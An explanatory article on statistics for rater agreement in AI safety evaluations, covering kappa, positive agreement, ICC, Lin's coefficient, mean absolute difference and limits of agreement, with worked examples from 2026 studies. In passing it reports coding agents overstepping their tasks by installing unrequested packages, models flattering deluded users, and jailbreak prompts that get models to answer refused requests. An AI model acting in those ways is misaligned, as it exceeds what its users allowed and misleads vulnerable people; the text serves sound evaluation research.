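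Positive agreement also has a chance level. Two raters who marked 9% and 8% of transcripts at random would have a positive agreement of about 0.085. Correcting the observed 0.706 for chance gives (0.706 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085) = 0.68, which is exactly kappa. As failures become rarer, random marks almost never coincide, so the correction shrinks and kappa approaches positive agreement.

Positive agreement is especially useful when raters have to find events inside a long transcript. Suppose two raters highlight false claims in an agent's log. Both highlight the same 6 claims, the first rater highlights 4 others, and the second highlights 2 others. Positive agreement is 12/18 = 0.67. To compute kappa, the evaluator first has to divide the log into units, and the result depends on how many there are. If each false claim occupies one unit, kappa is 0.40 with 20 units, 0.63 with 100 and 0.66 with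 1,000, while positive agreement stays at 0.67.

Sleep researchers face a similar task when experts mark spindles, which are brief bursts of brain activity, in a long recording. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* compared pairs of experts sample by sample, using both kappa and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it equals positive agreement whichever expert serves as the reference. Counting by sample gives long events more weight than short ones. An evaluator who counts whole events needs a rule for when two overlapping highlights are the same event.

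### How four 2026 evaluations handled the problem

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their tasks, for example by installing packages nobody asked for. Three people labelled 200 agent runs to check the LLM judges, with the majority label as the reference. Gemini-3-Flash, the judge used for the published rates, agreed with that label on 92.5% of runs for unnecessary changes to the environment and 93.5% for excessive use of resources, but the kappas were −0.01 and −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes these low kappas largely to the prevalence paradox, in which violations are so rare that a few disagreements push agreement below the level expected by chance.

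Rarity is only part of the explanation. The kappa for environment changes is negative, which happens only when *ad* is smaller than *bc*. With 15 disagreements, *bc* could be at most 56, while a single shared violation would have made *ad* 184, so the judge and the annotators had no violation in common. To two decimal places, the published kappa fits only one split, in which one side flagged 1 run and the other flagged 14 different runs. Against the human labels, the judge therefore either raised 14 false alarms or missed 14 violations. The benchmark reports environment violations in up to 53% of runs for one agent, but this check contains no confirmed case of the judge detecting one.

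The same study shows why kappa should not be reported alone. On resource use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the annotators on 98% of runs and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48%, but their kappas were nearly the same, at −0.01 and 0.01. DeepSeek must have flagged about half the runs, since the annotators flagged very few. Negative agreement distinguishes the two judges, at about 0.99 for Claude and 0.65 for DeepSeek.

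van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, reworded moral dilemmas from Reddit to see whether models would change their verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas. On whether the edit had changed the intended feature, they agreed 98% of the time with a kappa of 0.00. One reviewer had said "yes" to all 100, and when a rater uses only one label, observed and expected agreement are always equal. That kappa could not have been anything but zero.

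Two of their other checks show how much kappa can depend on one item. For both coherence and the overall verdict, one reviewer failed 1 dilemma and the other failed 5. Kappa was 0.32 for coherence, where both reviewers failed one of the same dilemmas, and −0.02 for the overall verdict, where they had none in common.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe these results as a kappa paradox caused by extreme base rates. Base rates do not explain the result for the check for unintended changes, where the reviewers flagged 19 and 8 dilemmas and agreed on 75 of the 100. They flagged only one dilemma in common, when random flagging would have produced between one and two on average. Positive agreement was 0.07, and the reviewers were evidently looking for different things, but AC1 would still have been 0.67.

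*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because kappa collapses when one label dominates. The study tested whether LLM judges favour answers that display citations, which required pairs of answers that were otherwise equivalent. Two annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs, with an AC1 of 0.918. Both labelled 183 pairs equivalent, so they agreed on a less common label only once and disagreed on 16 pairs. With only two labels, kappa would be between 0.07 and 0.10.

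Leaving out kappa did little harm here, because the claim was about the common label. Zhao and colleagues needed to know that most pairs were equivalent, and the 183 joint labels are direct evidence of that. An AC1 of 0.918 would be much less reassuring if the annotators had been looking for pairs that were not equivalent. Skewed labels also do not always lower kappa. In another of the study's samples, the annotators agreed on all 100 pairs and put 91 of them in the same category, so kappa would have been 1.

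Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, instead chose kappa over F1 because they expected mostly "no" labels from their LLM judges and considered kappa robust to class imbalance. They applied seven yes/no criteria, including whether the response validated a delusion, to 64 model responses to simulated users with psychosis. The three judges' kappas against a human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

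Kappa guards against inflated percent agreement, since a judge that always answers "no" has a kappa of zero. F1 for the "yes" label, which is the same as positive agreement, would also be zero. Both statistics change with how rare failures are. For the raters of fixed skill, kappa fell from 0.76 to 0.20 and positive agreement from 0.87 to 0.23 as failures became rarer.

Reese and colleagues also pool all seven criteria in their headline kappas, which can raise kappa when some criteria are met much more often than others. Suppose two raters answer "yes" at random 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. Kappa is zero on each criterion, but 0.64 when the two are combined. Reese and colleagues also report kappa for each criterion separately, and it ranges from 0.34 to 1.00.

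### Which figure to lead with

Kappa is a good main figure to report when the same two raters each gave every output one label and each marked at least ten failures and ten non-failures. Ten is a rule of thumb; with that many, changing one label changes kappa by about 0.1 at most. With fewer failures or non-failures, one label can change kappa much more. In one of Wongpakaran and colleagues' groups of 19 patients, kappa was 0.64 for a disorder that both raters diagnosed in one patient and disagreed about in one other, and 0.44 for a disorder that both diagnosed in one patient and disagreed about in two others.

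If either rater marked fewer than ten failures, an evaluation should report the counts first, then positive agreement, and state plainly that the sample contains too few failures to test whether the raters recognise them. Switching to AC1 does not fix this problem, which requires a larger sample or one chosen to contain more failures. For events that raters locate inside transcripts, the evaluation should first report positive agreement and the rule for matching events.

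Whichever statistic the report puts first, it should also give all four counts, both raters' failure rates, and positive and negative agreement. Readers who prefer PABAK or AC1 can calculate them from the counts. The entry for the running example would be "κ = 0.68; 12 cases marked as failures by both raters, 6 by the primary scorer only, 4 by the second rater only, and 178 by neither; failure rates 9% (primary scorer) and 8% (second rater); positive agreement 0.71, negative agreement 0.97."

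## What does a correlation between two raters' subscores show, and what does it miss?

Suppose the primary scorer gives six transcripts severity subscores of 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the second rater gives the same transcripts 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.00, the highest possible, although the second rater scores every transcript 2 points higher. If a severity of 7 or more counted as a failure, the primary scorer would report two failures and the second rater three.

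### Spacing and order

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

Here x_i and y_i are the two raters' scores for transcript *i*, and x̄ and ȳ are the raters' averages. Each score enters the formula as a distance from that rater's own average, so adding 2 to all of one rater's scores does not change *r*. Multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change it either. A second rater who halved each of the primary scorer's scores and added 3 would also produce an *r* of 1.00.

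Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. It shows whether the raters put the transcripts in the same order, while Pearson's also depends on whether they space the scores similarly. If the second rater had given the six transcripts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, Spearman's correlation would still be 1.00, but Pearson's would fall to 0.86 because that rater would have scored the last transcript as far worse than the others.

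When failures are rare, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can both be high even if the raters' severity scores for those failures are unrelated. Suppose both raters give 0 to the same 180 of 200 transcripts. On the other 20, each rater uses the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 equally often, but the two raters' scores are unrelated. Across all 200 transcripts, Pearson's correlation is 0.94 and Spearman's is above 0.99. Among the 20 failures, both are zero. The high correlations show only that the raters separated the same failures from the harmless transcripts, which kappa already measures. To check whether raters agree about severity, an evaluator should also compute the correlation among the failures alone.

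### Coefficients that count a constant gap

Lin's concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, adds a penalty for the difference between the raters' averages:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

The covariance s_xy measures how much the two raters' scores vary together, and s_x² and s_y² are the variances of each rater's scores. In the six-transcript example, all three equal 5.81 and the squared difference between the raters' averages is 4, so ρ_c = 11.61/15.61 = 0.74. The coefficient reaches 1 only if the raters agree exactly on every transcript's score.

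The intraclass correlation (ICC) can include the same penalty. It treats the raters' scores as repeated measurements of one quantity, like two weighings of the same person. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive it from a model in which each score is a sum of four parts:

x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + v_ij

The score that rater *j* gives output *i* consists of the overall average μ, the output's true distance from that average (r_i), the rater's general tendency to score high or low (c_j), and noise (v_ij). If σ_r², σ_c² and σ_v² are the variances of the last three parts, there are two main forms of the ICC:

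- consistency ICC = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)
- absolute-agreement ICC = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v²)

In the six-transcript example, the variance between outputs is 6.97, the variance between raters is 2, and there is no noise. The consistency ICC is therefore 1.00, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 6.97/8.97 = 0.78. Lin's coefficient is slightly lower only because its usual formula divides by the number of transcripts, while the ICC divides by that number minus one. With 200 transcripts, the difference is negligible.

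A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC suggests that one rater scores higher than the other. In that case, Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both. They also describe an F-test for this bias, but warn that with many transcripts it can be significant even when the bias is small. For example, if two raters' scores have a noise standard deviation of 1 point and their averages differ by 0.3, the expected F value with 200 transcripts is about 10. This is clearly significant, but the bias adds only 0.045 to the denominator of the absolute-agreement ICC.

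### Which ICC suits a single primary scorer

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists four questions that determine which ICC to use. The answers for the running example are as follows:

| Question | Answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same raters score every output? | Yes, both scored all 200 | Two-way model |
| Do the raters stand in for a larger group? | Either answer | The formula is the same |
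| Will the results use single scores or averages? | Single scores, since 1,000 transcripts have only one | Single-score form |
| Does the order matter, or the actual values? | The actual values | Absolute agreement |

The result is the two-way, single-score, absolute-agreement ICC, written ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1). For two raters and *n* outputs, the formula is:

ICC(A,1) = (MS_O − MS_E) / [MS_O + MS_E + (2/*n*)(MS_R − MS_E)]

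MS_O, MS_R and MS_E are the mean squares for outputs, raters and residual error, which any analysis-of-variance program will produce.

The ICC can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated for one rater's scores or for the average of several. Averaging the scores of *k* raters reduces the effect of their individual biases and noise, and raises the single-rater ICC to *k* × ICC / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC]. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured how serious the factual errors of 21 open-weight models were, on a nine-level scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication). Three experts rescored 519 answers without seeing the judges' scores or which model had written each answer. Their ICC was 0.85 for the average of all three but 0.66 for one expert. An evaluation that relies on one scorer should report the single-rater ICC.

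The same caution applies to *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026), a study of whether the grading scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The absolute-agreement ICC between people and LLMs was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, but these figures compare the average of the 12 people with the average of the six models. For individual models compared with the human average on the 0–5 scale, the ICC ranged from 0.60 for a small Mistral model to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

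Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 the weakest. The evidence for a general rule is limited, because the differences between scales are small and their ranking changes between benchmarks. The 0–10 scale had the highest ICC on MT-Bench, and 0–100 had the highest on STS-B, a benchmark for rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

There is firmer evidence that a judge's scores on different scales do not always agree, even after rescaling. After Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a common range, the average ICC across the three scales was 0.96 on moral dilemmas but 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that disagreement may be random, since the models ran at a temperature of 1, which lets their output vary between runs. Still, a second rater should use the same scale as the primary scorer, or a difference between scales may look like a difference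 between raters.

Two raters are also too few to show how much raters in general differ. The estimate of σ_c² is based on a single difference between the two raters' averages, and a third rater might be much stricter than both. The radiology review cites a suggestion to use at least three raters and a varied sample of at least 30 items.

### Weighted kappa for short ordered scales

Some rubrics ask for an ordered category, such as "none", "minor", "moderate" or "severe", instead of a number. Weighted kappa suits these scales because, unlike unweighted kappa, it makes larger disagreements count for more:

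κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average weighted disagreement between the raters, and D_e is the average expected if one rater's scores were shuffled among the outputs. Disagreements of one, two and three categories count as 1, 2 and 3 with linear weights, and as 1, 4 and 9 with quadratic weights.

In an example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. They disagreed on ten recordings, always by one category. Unweighted kappa was 0.55, linear weighted kappa 0.66 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.77. The weighted versions are higher because they give more weight to larger disagreements, and the experts had none of the two-category disagreements that randomly shuffled labels would often have produced.

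With quadratic weights, D_o is the average squared gap between the raters' scores, and D_e equals the denominator of Lin's formula. Quadratic weighted kappa for two raters therefore equals Lin's coefficient, and it estimates the absolute-agreement ICC. For the 60,568 answers in Wang's data that two LLM judges both scored, quadratic weighted kappa and the single-score ICC were both 0.374, while linear weighted kappa was 0.285.

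Low chance agreement raises kappa for a given level of observed agreement, so Wang is mistaken in saying that it depresses kappa on the nine-level scale. The ICC was equally low, so the figures reflect real differences between the judges' scores, relative to how much the answers varied. Some of those differences come from drawing each answer's two judges from a rotating pool of eight. Because no pair scored every answer, the calculation could not separate a judge's general leniency from noise.

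For the six transcripts at the start of this section, the coefficients range from below zero to 1:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and consistency ICC | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.78 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient and quadratic weighted kappa | 0.74 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.38 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.09 |

The guide recommends linear weights for studies of agreement and quadratic weights for studies of reliability. Linear weighted kappa is easier to interpret, because a value of 0.38 means the raters' average gap is 62% of what it would be if the scores were shuffled. The report has to name the weights, since the same scores give a kappa of 0.38 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

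### Why similar outputs lower a correlation

Every coefficient in that table depends on how much the outputs differ from one another. Suppose two raters have no bias, and each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their expected correlation depends on the spread of true severities:

| Standard deviation of true severity | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 |
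| 1 point | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20 |

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The raters are equally precise in all three rows.

In the grading-scale study, for example, the average gap between the human and LLM averages on the 0–5 scale was about half a point for both STS-B and SummEval, a set of news summaries, but the ICC was 0.91 for STS-B and 0.58 for SummEval. If the squared gaps were also similar, the STS-B scores must have been spread about twice as widely as the SummEval scores, which is plausible because STS-B includes both unrelated sentences and near-copies.

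Pooling different kinds of material can raise the correlation, as it can raise kappa. The human–LLM ICC was 0.85 across all six benchmarks, but below 0.6 on three of them. Differences between benchmarks count as differences between outputs, so they raise the pooled ICC even if raters struggle to distinguish the outputs within a benchmark.

Range restriction also complicates comparisons between groups of raters. *ERRORQUAKE* reports a higher figure for experts (0.66) than for LLM judges (0.374), but this doesn't show that experts are more reliable, because the two figures come from different samples. The experts scored a sample drawn from five bands of severity, while the judges' figure comes from ordinary answers, of which only about 1% to 10% per model scored 2.5 or higher. If experts and judges made equally large errors, the standard deviation of true severity would have to be 1.8 times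 as large in the experts' sample to produce these figures. A sample chosen to cover the whole scale could well be that varied.

If an evaluator knows the correlation in a varied set and the spread of scores in both sets, a rough conversion is possible:

new correlation = 1 − (1 − old correlation) × (old variance / new variance)

The variances are those of the observed scores. With a correlation of 0.90 and a variance of 10 in the varied set, and a variance of 2 in the new set, the estimate is 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. The formula assumes that raters make equally large errors in both sets, which may be false if, for instance, they find harmless transcripts easy and borderline ones hard. Scoring a random sample of the new material twice is safer.

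### How much 40 transcripts can show

Anthropic, which built *Bloom*, tested 11 judge models on 40 transcripts that the tool's developers had labelled by hand. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, at 0.23.

A correlation from 40 transcripts is fairly uncertain. The usual method for calculating an interval, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

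z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

For the unrounded value of 0.856, z is 1.28. A common approximation for the standard error with Spearman's correlation is √[(1 + ρ²/2) / (*n* − 3)], which here is 0.19. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.93. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 gives about 0.54 to 0.87. Both judges scored the same transcripts, so the evidence that Opus 4.1 did better is stronger than the overlap between the intervals suggests.

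The interval covers only the uncertainty from having 40 transcripts. Picking the best of 11 judges also tends to make the chosen judge's figure somewhat too high, because that judge was likely lucky as well as good. Gupta and colleagues add that the Claude judges probably had an advantage, since the team refined the prompts in response to those models' mistakes.

The check also used only three or four transcripts per behaviour (40 across 12 behaviours), so it gives little evidence of how well the judge scores any particular one. Range restriction may also apply, because the set mixes different behaviours and types of interaction. In *Bloom*'s published results, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never reached the failure threshold for sycophancy towards deluded users. If its transcripts for that behaviour received nearly identical scores, the judge's correlation with people on them could be much lower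 than 0.86.

### When a correlation is enough

Evaluators can rely on a correlation when they will use only the order of the scores. If a team has time to read the 50 most severe transcripts out of 1,200, it does not matter whether the primary scorer gives them 7s or 9s, as long as they rank above the rest. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* similarly notes that consistency is enough when researchers choose photographs of the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but that choosing faces above a preset score requires absolute agreement.

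A constant bias also matters less when the same scorer rates both models being compared. If the primary scorer rates every transcript 2 points too high, both models' average severities rise by 2, so the difference between them doesn't change. This holds only if the bias is the same for both models. An LLM judge that is lenient towards models from its own developer would distort the comparison, but the correlation across all transcripts might barely change.

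A correlation doesn't show whether raters agree on the level of the scores, and an average severity, a release limit or a failure rate based on a cut-off depends on that level. In *ERRORQUAKE*'s sample of 519 answers, each expert's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the judges' scores, so experts and judges ranked the answers similarly. But when an expert audited 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0, a "moderate error", the expert found that about a third deserved only 0 or 0.5.

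In a separate pilot of 100 answers, the judges gave 2.5 or more to every answer that a human rater had scored that high, but the human had flagged only 18% of the answers the judges flagged. These results are consistent with the judges flagging 11 answers as severe and the human flagging two of those. Two answers are too few to show that the judges catch every severe error, but an evaluator who used the judges' scores to count severe errors would have reported 11 instead of 2.

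*Bloom*'s failure rate also depends on how high the scores are, because it uses a threshold of 7. If Opus 4.1 had scored every transcript one point higher, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.86, but the reported failure rate could be very different. Gupta and colleagues recognise that the extremes of the scale matter more for this purpose than the whole distribution, and they also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. That comparison is better evidence for the failure rate than the correlation is, because the high group starts at the threshold.

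## How large a difference between two raters' subscores is acceptable?

A correlation has no units, so it cannot show whether two raters typically differ by half a point or by three. The mean absolute difference (MAD) can, because it averages the size of the gaps between their scores. The mean signed difference also keeps their direction:

- MAD = (1/*n*) Σ|y_i − x_i|
- mean signed difference = (1/*n*) Σ(y_i − x_i)

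Here x_i and y_i are the primary scorer's and the second rater's scores for transcript *i*, and *n* is the number of transcripts. When one rater serves as the reference, the mean absolute difference is usually called mean absolute error (MAE), and the mean signed difference is usually called bias.

The acceptable mean absolute difference between two raters' subscores depends on the evaluation. A difference is small enough if it would not change the conclusion drawn from the scores, and the mean absolute difference alone is not enough to determine that.

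### Offset and scatter

Suppose the primary scorer gives four transcripts severities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. One colleague gives them 3, 5, 7 and 9, and another gives them 3, 3, 7 and 7. Both colleagues have a MAD of 1 from the primary scorer. The first colleague's mean signed difference is +1, and subtracting 1 from each of their scores removes the disagreement. The second colleague's mean signed difference is 0, and shifting all their scores by the same amount would not reduce the MAD.

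An offset shifts the average severity by its full amount, no matter how many transcripts there are. Scatter mostly cancels out in an average, but it makes each individual score less trustworthy. Correcting an offset puts both raters on the same level but doesn't show whose level is right, and it works only if the offset is similar across the whole scale.

The two figures together show how much of the disagreement comes from the second rater scoring higher and how much from that rater scoring lower. Averaged over all items, the higher scores contribute (MAD + mean signed difference)/2 and the lower scores contribute (MAD − mean signed difference)/2. With a MAD of 1 and a mean signed difference of +0.6, these contributions are 0.8 and 0.2.

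### Limits of agreement

An average gap says little about the worst cases. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed a range that should contain about 95% of the differences:

limits of agreement = mean signed difference ± 1.96*s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the signed differences. Their example compares two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation of 0.94 and a mean signed difference of only −2.1 litres per minute. Their published readings give a MAD of 29. The limits, which they rounded to two standard deviations, ran from −80 to +76, too wide for clinical use.

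If the differences follow a normal distribution and there is no offset, *s* is about 1.25 times the MAD. A MAD of 1 then gives limits of about ±2.5, so one transcript in twenty would have a larger gap. If every difference is +1, the MAD is also 1, but both limits are +1.

The limits are estimates, and Bland and Altman give their standard error as roughly √(3*s*²/*n*). With an *s* of 1.25 and 200 transcripts, each limit is uncertain by about ±0.3 points and the mean signed difference by about ±0.17. With 40 transcripts, the uncertainty in each limit grows to about ±0.7.

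The method assumes that the differences are roughly normal and about the same size across the scale. Bland and Altman recommend checking this by plotting each difference against the average of the two scores. Severity scores often don't meet these assumptions, because raters agree exactly on harmless transcripts and differ only on the failures.

### When most scores are zero

Suppose two raters score 100 transcripts and both give 0 to 90 of them. On each of the other 10, the first rater gives 3 and the second gives 8. The correlation is 1.00, and the mean absolute difference is 0.5 overall but 5 among those ten. The limits of agreement (first rater minus second) are about −3.5 to +2.5, so all ten disagreements fall outside them.

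A rater who gave every transcript 0 without reading it would have a MAD of 0.8 from the rater who gave the 8s and 0.3 from the rater who gave the 3s. The MAD of 0.5 between the two raters who read the transcripts is therefore much less impressive than it looks, because by this measure the rater who gave the 3s agrees more closely with the rater who read nothing.

An evaluator can calculate this yardstick for any set of scores by assigning every transcript the median reference score, which is the fixed score with the lowest MAD. If more than half of the reference scores are 0, the median is 0 and the yardstick is the average reference score. The evaluator should also report the MAD among transcripts that at least one rater scored above 0. Selecting only those that the reference rater scored above 0 would leave out the other rater's false alarms.

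### Normalised errors

The length of the scale is the simplest yardstick. A MAD of 1 is 10% of a scale from 0 to 10 but 25% of a scale from 1 to 5. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, normalised their errors in order to compare LLM graders across four benchmarks. When they gave GPT-4.1 the scoring rubric in a single prompt, its normalised MAE against expert scores was:

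| Benchmark | Material | Normalised MAE |
|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School essays | 0.134 |
| BioTAQ | Written answers about biology | 0.120 |
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 |
| TwistDNA | Logs of agents trying to order DNA | 0.038 |

GPT-4.1's error on TwistDNA is less than half its error on HarmBench, but this doesn't mean that it graded TwistDNA better. The two sets of expert scores may differ in how closely a single fixed score would match them.

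In the RAND results, four models using an automatically optimised prompt had the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, and identical results when compared with a baseline grader. This is most likely because all four gave every log the same score. On HarmBench, four models using a rewritten rubric had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. A grader that always gave 0 would have about the same error if a little under half the responses were harmful.

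If those are the errors of a fixed score, GPT-4.1 reduced the error by about 80% on TwistDNA and 78% on HarmBench, so it performed about equally well on both. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, had an error of 0.346 on HarmBench, a reduction of only about a fifth.

### StrongREJECT and its re-measurements

In 2024, one study published bias, error and rank correlation side by side, which shows how differently they can rate the same evaluator. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested automated evaluators of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Five people rated how far each of 1,361 responses fulfilled the request. Souly and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the median as the reference. These are six of the nine evaluators:

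| Evaluator | Bias | MAE, all responses | MAE where humans gave more than 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.39 |
| PAIR judge prompt | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.90 |
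| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.85 |

The moderation filter had the fourth-lowest error of the nine across all responses, but the highest on responses that humans scored above 0. It did well overall because it gave low scores and, as the published figures imply, humans gave about 76% of the responses a 0.

A rater who always gave 0 would have done about as well, with an error between 0.18 and 0.20, lower than that of five of the nine evaluators. That error would equal the average human score. The filter's bias and error show that it scored responses too low by an average of (0.197 + 0.161)/2 = 0.179, and no score can be below 0, so the average human score was at least 0.179. The other rows imply that it was at most about 0.20.

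The rank correlation compares how humans and each evaluator ordered the jailbreak methods by average score, so it does not show whether they ranked individual responses alike. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT model had the highest rank correlation, although the rubric version had the lower error.

Those results used GPT-4o-mini to apply the rubric. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, applied it to StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses with three smaller judge models and found errors of 0.240, 0.384 and 0.389, instead of 0.077. All three errors are larger than the error from always giving 0. In a separate test, the same judges often scored refusals above zero, with an average error of about 0.30. An error measured with one judge model therefore does not carry over to another model using the same rubric.

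Davis and colleagues also tried a plain yes/no question. Its errors were lower, from 0.165 to 0.191, but its F1 score (positive agreement) was as low as 0.07 with one of the judges. As they point out, an evaluator that rarely reports a success can get a low MAE when successes are rare, and only 21% of these responses were successes. Their own method, which has a model guess the request from the response alone, had errors of 0.136 to 0.154 and F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.69.

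### The gap between two people

A difference of 10 points out of 100 between an LLM judge and an expert may be no larger than the difference between two experts. In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 75 medical research "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions and code for AI agents, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experts' MAD was 13.8. The median difference was 9.0 and the largest was 50.6, so a minority of large disagreements raised the mean.

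Hou and colleagues then compared their automated auditor with the average of the two experts. The bias was only −1.4, but the limits of agreement ran from −29.0 to +26.2. The auditor's scores were close to the experts' on average, but its score for a particular skill could differ from theirs by almost 30 points.

They conclude that the auditor disagreed with the experts no more than the experts disagreed with each other, because the standard deviation of the absolute gaps was 9.5 for the auditor and 12.4 for the experts. That statistic measures how much the gaps vary, not how large they are. An auditor that always scored exactly 30 points too high would have a standard deviation of zero. The auditor was also compared with the average of two experts' scores, which makes agreement easier because averaging removes some of their individual noise.

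The root mean square gap, which is the square root of the average squared gap, allows a fairer comparison. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that it is more sensitive to large deviations than MAD. The published figures imply a root mean square gap of about 19 points between the two experts and, on average, about 17 between the auditor and either expert. These gaps roughly support the conclusion, although the argument given for it is invalid.

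The agreement between the human experts was an imprecise benchmark. They did not practise scoring together beforehand, and two people divided the work of "Expert 1". Their agreement also varied by type of skill. They chose different release categories for 1 of the 15 skills for designing study protocols, but for all 15 skills for academic writing. When experts disagree this much, matching their level of agreement is a low standard, and a clearer rubric may help more than a better judge.

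The acceptable difference also depends on which human graders set the standard. In the RAND study, graders without relevant expertise had normalised errors of 0.159 on the essays and 0.187 on the biology answers, both higher than GPT-4.1's. The study had only three such graders per benchmark, and the difference on biology was not statistically significant after allowing for variation between individual graders. If biologists would otherwise do the grading, the gap between two biologists would be a more relevant standard.

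### The effect the evaluation must detect

Bland and Altman say that the acceptable difference is a matter of judgement and should ideally be set in advance. For the breathing meters, they suggest that a gap of 10 litres per minute would not affect a patient's treatment, while a gap of 100 probably would. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement* explains that deciding in advance helps avoid bias in judging whether the agreement is good enough.

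The acceptable difference depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 0.5 points in average severity between two models, with 600 transcripts from each. If the raters have a MAD of 1, all of it from random scatter, each rater's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. When one rater scores both models, that noise adds a standard error of only about 0.05 points to the difference between the averages, so a MAD of 1 is acceptable.

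If one rater scores the first model and another scores the second, a constant 1-point offset between the raters would create a false difference twice as large as the effect, and scoring more transcripts would not remove it. If the developer wants to know if a single transcript became less severe after a change to the model, random disagreement with a mean absolute difference of 1 is too much even without a constant offset, because two scores of the same transcript could easily differ by 2 points.

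### Small gaps near a pass mark

Suppose a severity of 7 or more counts as a failure, and the second rater scores every transcript 1 point higher than the primary scorer. The raters then disagree about failure only on the transcripts that the primary scorer gave a 6. There could be 2 of these in a set of 200, or 80, and the MAD would be 1 in both cases.

Scatter has a similar effect. For two equally noisy raters with no offset and a MAD of 1, the chance of opposite verdicts depends on how far a transcript's true severity is from the pass mark:

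| Distance from the pass mark | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 23% |
| 2 points | 2% |
| 3 points | Less than 0.1% |

A report that uses a pass mark should therefore include the number of scores within about a point of it, along with the counts and kappa for the resulting verdicts. In MedSkillAudit, the release categories have boundaries at 60, 75 and 85. The experts' scores differed by 13.8 points on average, which is more than the width of the category from 75 to 84, and the experts chose the same category for only 28 of the 75 skills.

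The pass mark also has to be explicit. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0. For any other response, it converts ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is from a 1–5 scale to 0–1, then averages them. Davis and colleagues say the original rubric sets no threshold, so they counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Under that rule, a response rated 3 on both scales fails with a score of 0.5, but one more point on either scale raises the score to 0.625 and makes it pass.

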